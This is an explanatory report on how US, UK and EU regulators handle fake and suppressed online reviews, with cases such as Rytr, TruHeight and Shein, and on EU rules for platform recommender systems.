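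On the same day, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, including one that wrote customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC had complained that this tool filled reviews with specific details unrelated to the user's input, so anyone who posted one would be posting something false. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. But the FTC never alleged that any of Rytr's reviews had appeared online.

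Two commissioners had opposed the order in 2024, and by December 2025 one of them, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman. He and Mark Meador were then the only active members of a commission that normally has five, as Wiggin & Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* notes. They concluded that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation and that the original complaint hadn't described a violation of the FTC Act. They argued mainly that the case rested on what customers might do with the tool, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. They also objected that the order had in effect banned a type of software with lawful uses.

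The second objection is a good one, since an AI-written review can be honest, but it is weaker against a tool that makes up facts. If someone types "moving company, friendly, on time" and the tool adds a story about a piano and a narrow staircase, the review will be false unless the story happens to match their move. The commissioners could have allowed the software and banned invented details, though that would be harder to enforce.

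The Rule does generally cover brokers that sell finished fake reviews, according to the National Law Review. A business like Reputifly, the Singapore company that used AI to write reviews and paid people to post them, would therefore probably break the Rule if it operated in the United States.

In April 2026 the FTC filed a complaint against TruHeight, which sells supplements marketed as making children and teenagers taller. The agency alleged that employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, that customers got free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews, and that bots posing as real people praised the supplements on Facebook and Instagram. The fake reviews stayed up until at least November 2024, a few weeks after the Rule took effect, and the FTC accused the company of breaking it.

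According to the FTC, the final order sets a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two founders have to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, the maximum fine would have been about $159 million, and the actual payment comes to $250 per review, though it also settled the claims about height. Each future breach of the order could cost the full $53,088, which may deter the founders more than the original payment did.

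The law blog Inside Privacy reports that in May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised home repairs but allegedly employed no repair technicians. According to the complaint, the company created fake listings with local addresses and phone numbers. The owner, employees and their relatives allegedly posted five-star reviews of these listings, using photographs of real people to make the reviews convincing, and the company bought more reviews from outsiders. Customers paid a call-out fee or an annual membership, and the company then tried to find someone else to do the work, often without success.

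The government is asking for fines under the Rule in that case, though such a fraud would have been illegal without it. Reviews matter more when choosing a plumber than when buying a kettle, because a person with a burst pipe has little time to compare plumbers and can't send the repair back.

### The Shein settlement

On 24 November 2026 the FTC sued three companies in the Shein group, the online clothing retailer, and filed a proposed $100 million settlement the same day. Most of the allegations were not about reviews. The FTC says Shein delivered orders weeks or months late or not at all, employed five people to answer American customers' phone calls while shipping nearly a million packages a day to the United States, and made unsupported claims about its suppliers and cotton.

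Richards (2026), in *Did you order from Shein?*, describes two allegations about Shein's reviews. The first is that its software automatically approved four- and five-star reviews if they contained certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra checks that delayed or blocked them. The second is that Shein held back reviews from people who had returned their purchases, while presenting the remaining reviews as an accurate picture of what buyers thought.

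Leaving out reviews from people who returned their purchases can change a rating a lot. Suppose 80 people keep a dress and give it an average of 4.5 stars, while 20 return it and give it an average of 2. The overall average is 4.0, but a shop that drops those 20 reviews will show 4.5. The remaining reviews would all be genuine, so software that looks for fakes would find nothing wrong.

Shein allegedly hid reviews and implied that the rest were representative, which closely matches the conduct prohibited by the Rule's ban on suppression. It is less clear whether the FTC used the Rule against Shein. Neither Richards nor the Associated Press report *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) mentions the Rule. A local report, *FTC Seeking $100M from LA-Centered Online Fashion Retailer Shein* (2026), describes the suppression only as a violation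 of the law.

The FTC objected to this kind of filtering before the Rule existed. It charged another clothing retailer, Fashion Nova, with automatically posting reviews of four stars or more and never publishing the rest. Law360's *A Retailer's Cautionary Tale on Customer Review Suppression* explains that the charge rested on the FTC Act alone. The shoe seller Hey Dude paid $1.95 million over late shipping and suppressed reviews, the same combination as at Shein.

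The $100 million doesn't show what suppressing reviews costs a company, because the money is meant mainly to compensate customers, and a lawyer quoted in *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) said the case focused on people whose orders came late or never arrived. Those people are fairly easy to identify from Shein's records, but it would be almost impossible to work out who bought a dress because of a missing review.

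The order would ban Shein from suppressing negative reviews or reviews by customers who returned items, and the FTC could check its compliance for 15 years. Shein neither admits nor denies the allegations. As of 3 December 2026, the settlement still needed a judge's signature.

### The UK ban

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews in the United Kingdom since April 2025. A business may not write or commission them, or hide that it paid for a review. It also may not publish reviews in a misleading way, for instance by showing only the good ones. Any business that publishes reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones.

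The last duty is the biggest difference from US law, where the Rule doesn't make a website responsible for fake reviews just because it hosts them. It gives a website a legal reason to remove fake reviews even if doing so reduces its revenue, as it could at Amazon. How much the duty achieves depends on what counts as reasonable and on whether the regulator can tell a poor system from a good one that sellers have beaten.

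The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can decide for itself that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Before the Act, it had to go to court. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that since April 2026 the CMA has imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in refunds and compensation.

None of that money came from the five review investigations under way in October 2026. These concern the car marketplace Autotrader, the review company Feefo, the funeral provider Dignity, the food delivery service Just Eat and the pasta company Pasta Evangelists. Emma Cochrane, the CMA's head of consumer protection, wrote that she expected to give an update in the coming months. The CMA had by then settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. Reviews may be harder to investigate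 because showing that one is fake requires evidence about who wrote it, while anyone can see a fee that appears at the checkout.

Cochrane also warns that commissioning a fake review doesn't have to involve payment, and that asking staff to review the company's products could be enough. The TruHeight case is an extreme example of this.

### AI agents under UK law

The CMA has also published guidance applying existing consumer law to AI agents. When Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United Kingdom in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limitations, make it easy to control how much the agent does without asking, and avoid surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA, which says they are now fairer.

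These duties deal mostly with permission. They would help someone whose agent buys a vacuum cleaner they had only asked about, but would help less if the agent recommended the wrong one because it was in the top row or had paid-for reviews. The general rule against misleading people might require a company to disclose that its agent favours a sponsor, but the company didn't choose its agent's preference for the top row and may not know about it.

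### What the review laws miss

Some ways of improving a rating fall outside the US Rule altogether. In July 2025, DLA Piper listed three that came up in the FTC's case against NextMed, a company selling weight-loss programmes:

- asking only satisfied customers for reviews
- paying customers to remove or change honest negative reviews
- reporting negative reviews to the website as suspicious without good reason

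The FTC treats all three as possible violations of the FTC Act, but a company can't be fined for them under the Rule. Paying customers to remove their reviews can do as much damage as deleting the reviews, and the website's operator would see only a few customers changing their minds.

Sitejabber, a review platform, inflated sellers' ratings by surveying people who had just ordered something but hadn't received it yet, then counting their answers in the seller's rating. Without those answers, one business would have had an average of 2.19 stars from 1,443 reviews, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. The FTC ordered Sitejabber to stop but didn't make it pay anything.

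The Rule also barely covers film and music. It applies to reviews by customers, so the critics Bunker 15 paid to review its films probably fall outside it. Its ban on fake followers and views applies to social media, and probably doesn't extend to plays on Spotify. Prosecutors charged Michael Smith with wire fraud, a much older offence.

### Whether fake reviews have become rarer

Regulators announce the number of letters, cases and payments. These figures show how active the regulators have been, but not whether there are fewer fake reviews. A rise in cases could mean that more businesses are cheating or that regulators are looking harder.

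The limited evidence suggests that the trade in fake reviews has survived. Osborne's 2026 report describes sellers still recruiting reviewers on Facebook more than a year after the US Rule took effect. One report can't show whether the market would have been larger without the Rule.

A better test would repeat what He and colleagues did in 2020, counting the requests for reviews that appear in the Facebook groups each day and recording the commission sellers offer. If the law frightens reviewers or sellers, requests should fall, and reviewers might demand more money. Researchers would also need a comparison, such as groups that recruit reviewers for a country without a new law, because Amazon and Facebook often change their enforcement. Even then, a drop in requests might only mean that sellers had moved to private chats.

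### Recommender systems in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems on online platforms, which are services that publish what their users supply, such as social networks and marketplaces. A platform must explain in plain language in its terms the main parameters of its recommender system, including the most important criteria for choosing what a person sees and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering items, people must be able to switch between them easily at any time. The smallest companies are exempt.

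The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using someone's personal data to predict things like their tastes and interests. These platforms include Amazon's shop and Shein. Netflix doesn't count as a platform because it chooses its own catalogue, so these duties probably don't apply to its recommender system, the most thoroughly studied in this field. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

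Disclosing the main parameters tells people fairly little. A shop might truthfully say that it ranks products by past purchases, popularity and delivery time, and a shopper would still not know why one kettle came first. Spotify's general notice about Discovery Mode has the same weakness.

The option without profiling gives people more control if they can find it and keep it switched on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed after they had switched it off. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the option. Most people leave default settings alone, so the number is probably small.

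Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of removing personalised feeds in an experiment around the 2020 US election, published in *Science* in 2023. For three months, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both services. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

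People who choose to turn off profiling may react differently from people in an experiment. Shops also have no obvious equivalent of "newest first". The natural replacement for personalised recommendations there is a list of best-sellers, so shoppers who turn off profiling to avoid the algorithm's influence could end up seeing what everyone else buys. In Netflix's model, a list of hits made viewing much more concentrated.

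Letting shoppers switch off profiling could make bought reviews more valuable. Personalised rankings show a product mainly to the people predicted to want it, while a single list ordered by sales or star rating shows the same few products to everyone. A seller who buys enough reviews to top that list reaches every shopper who has switched profiling off.
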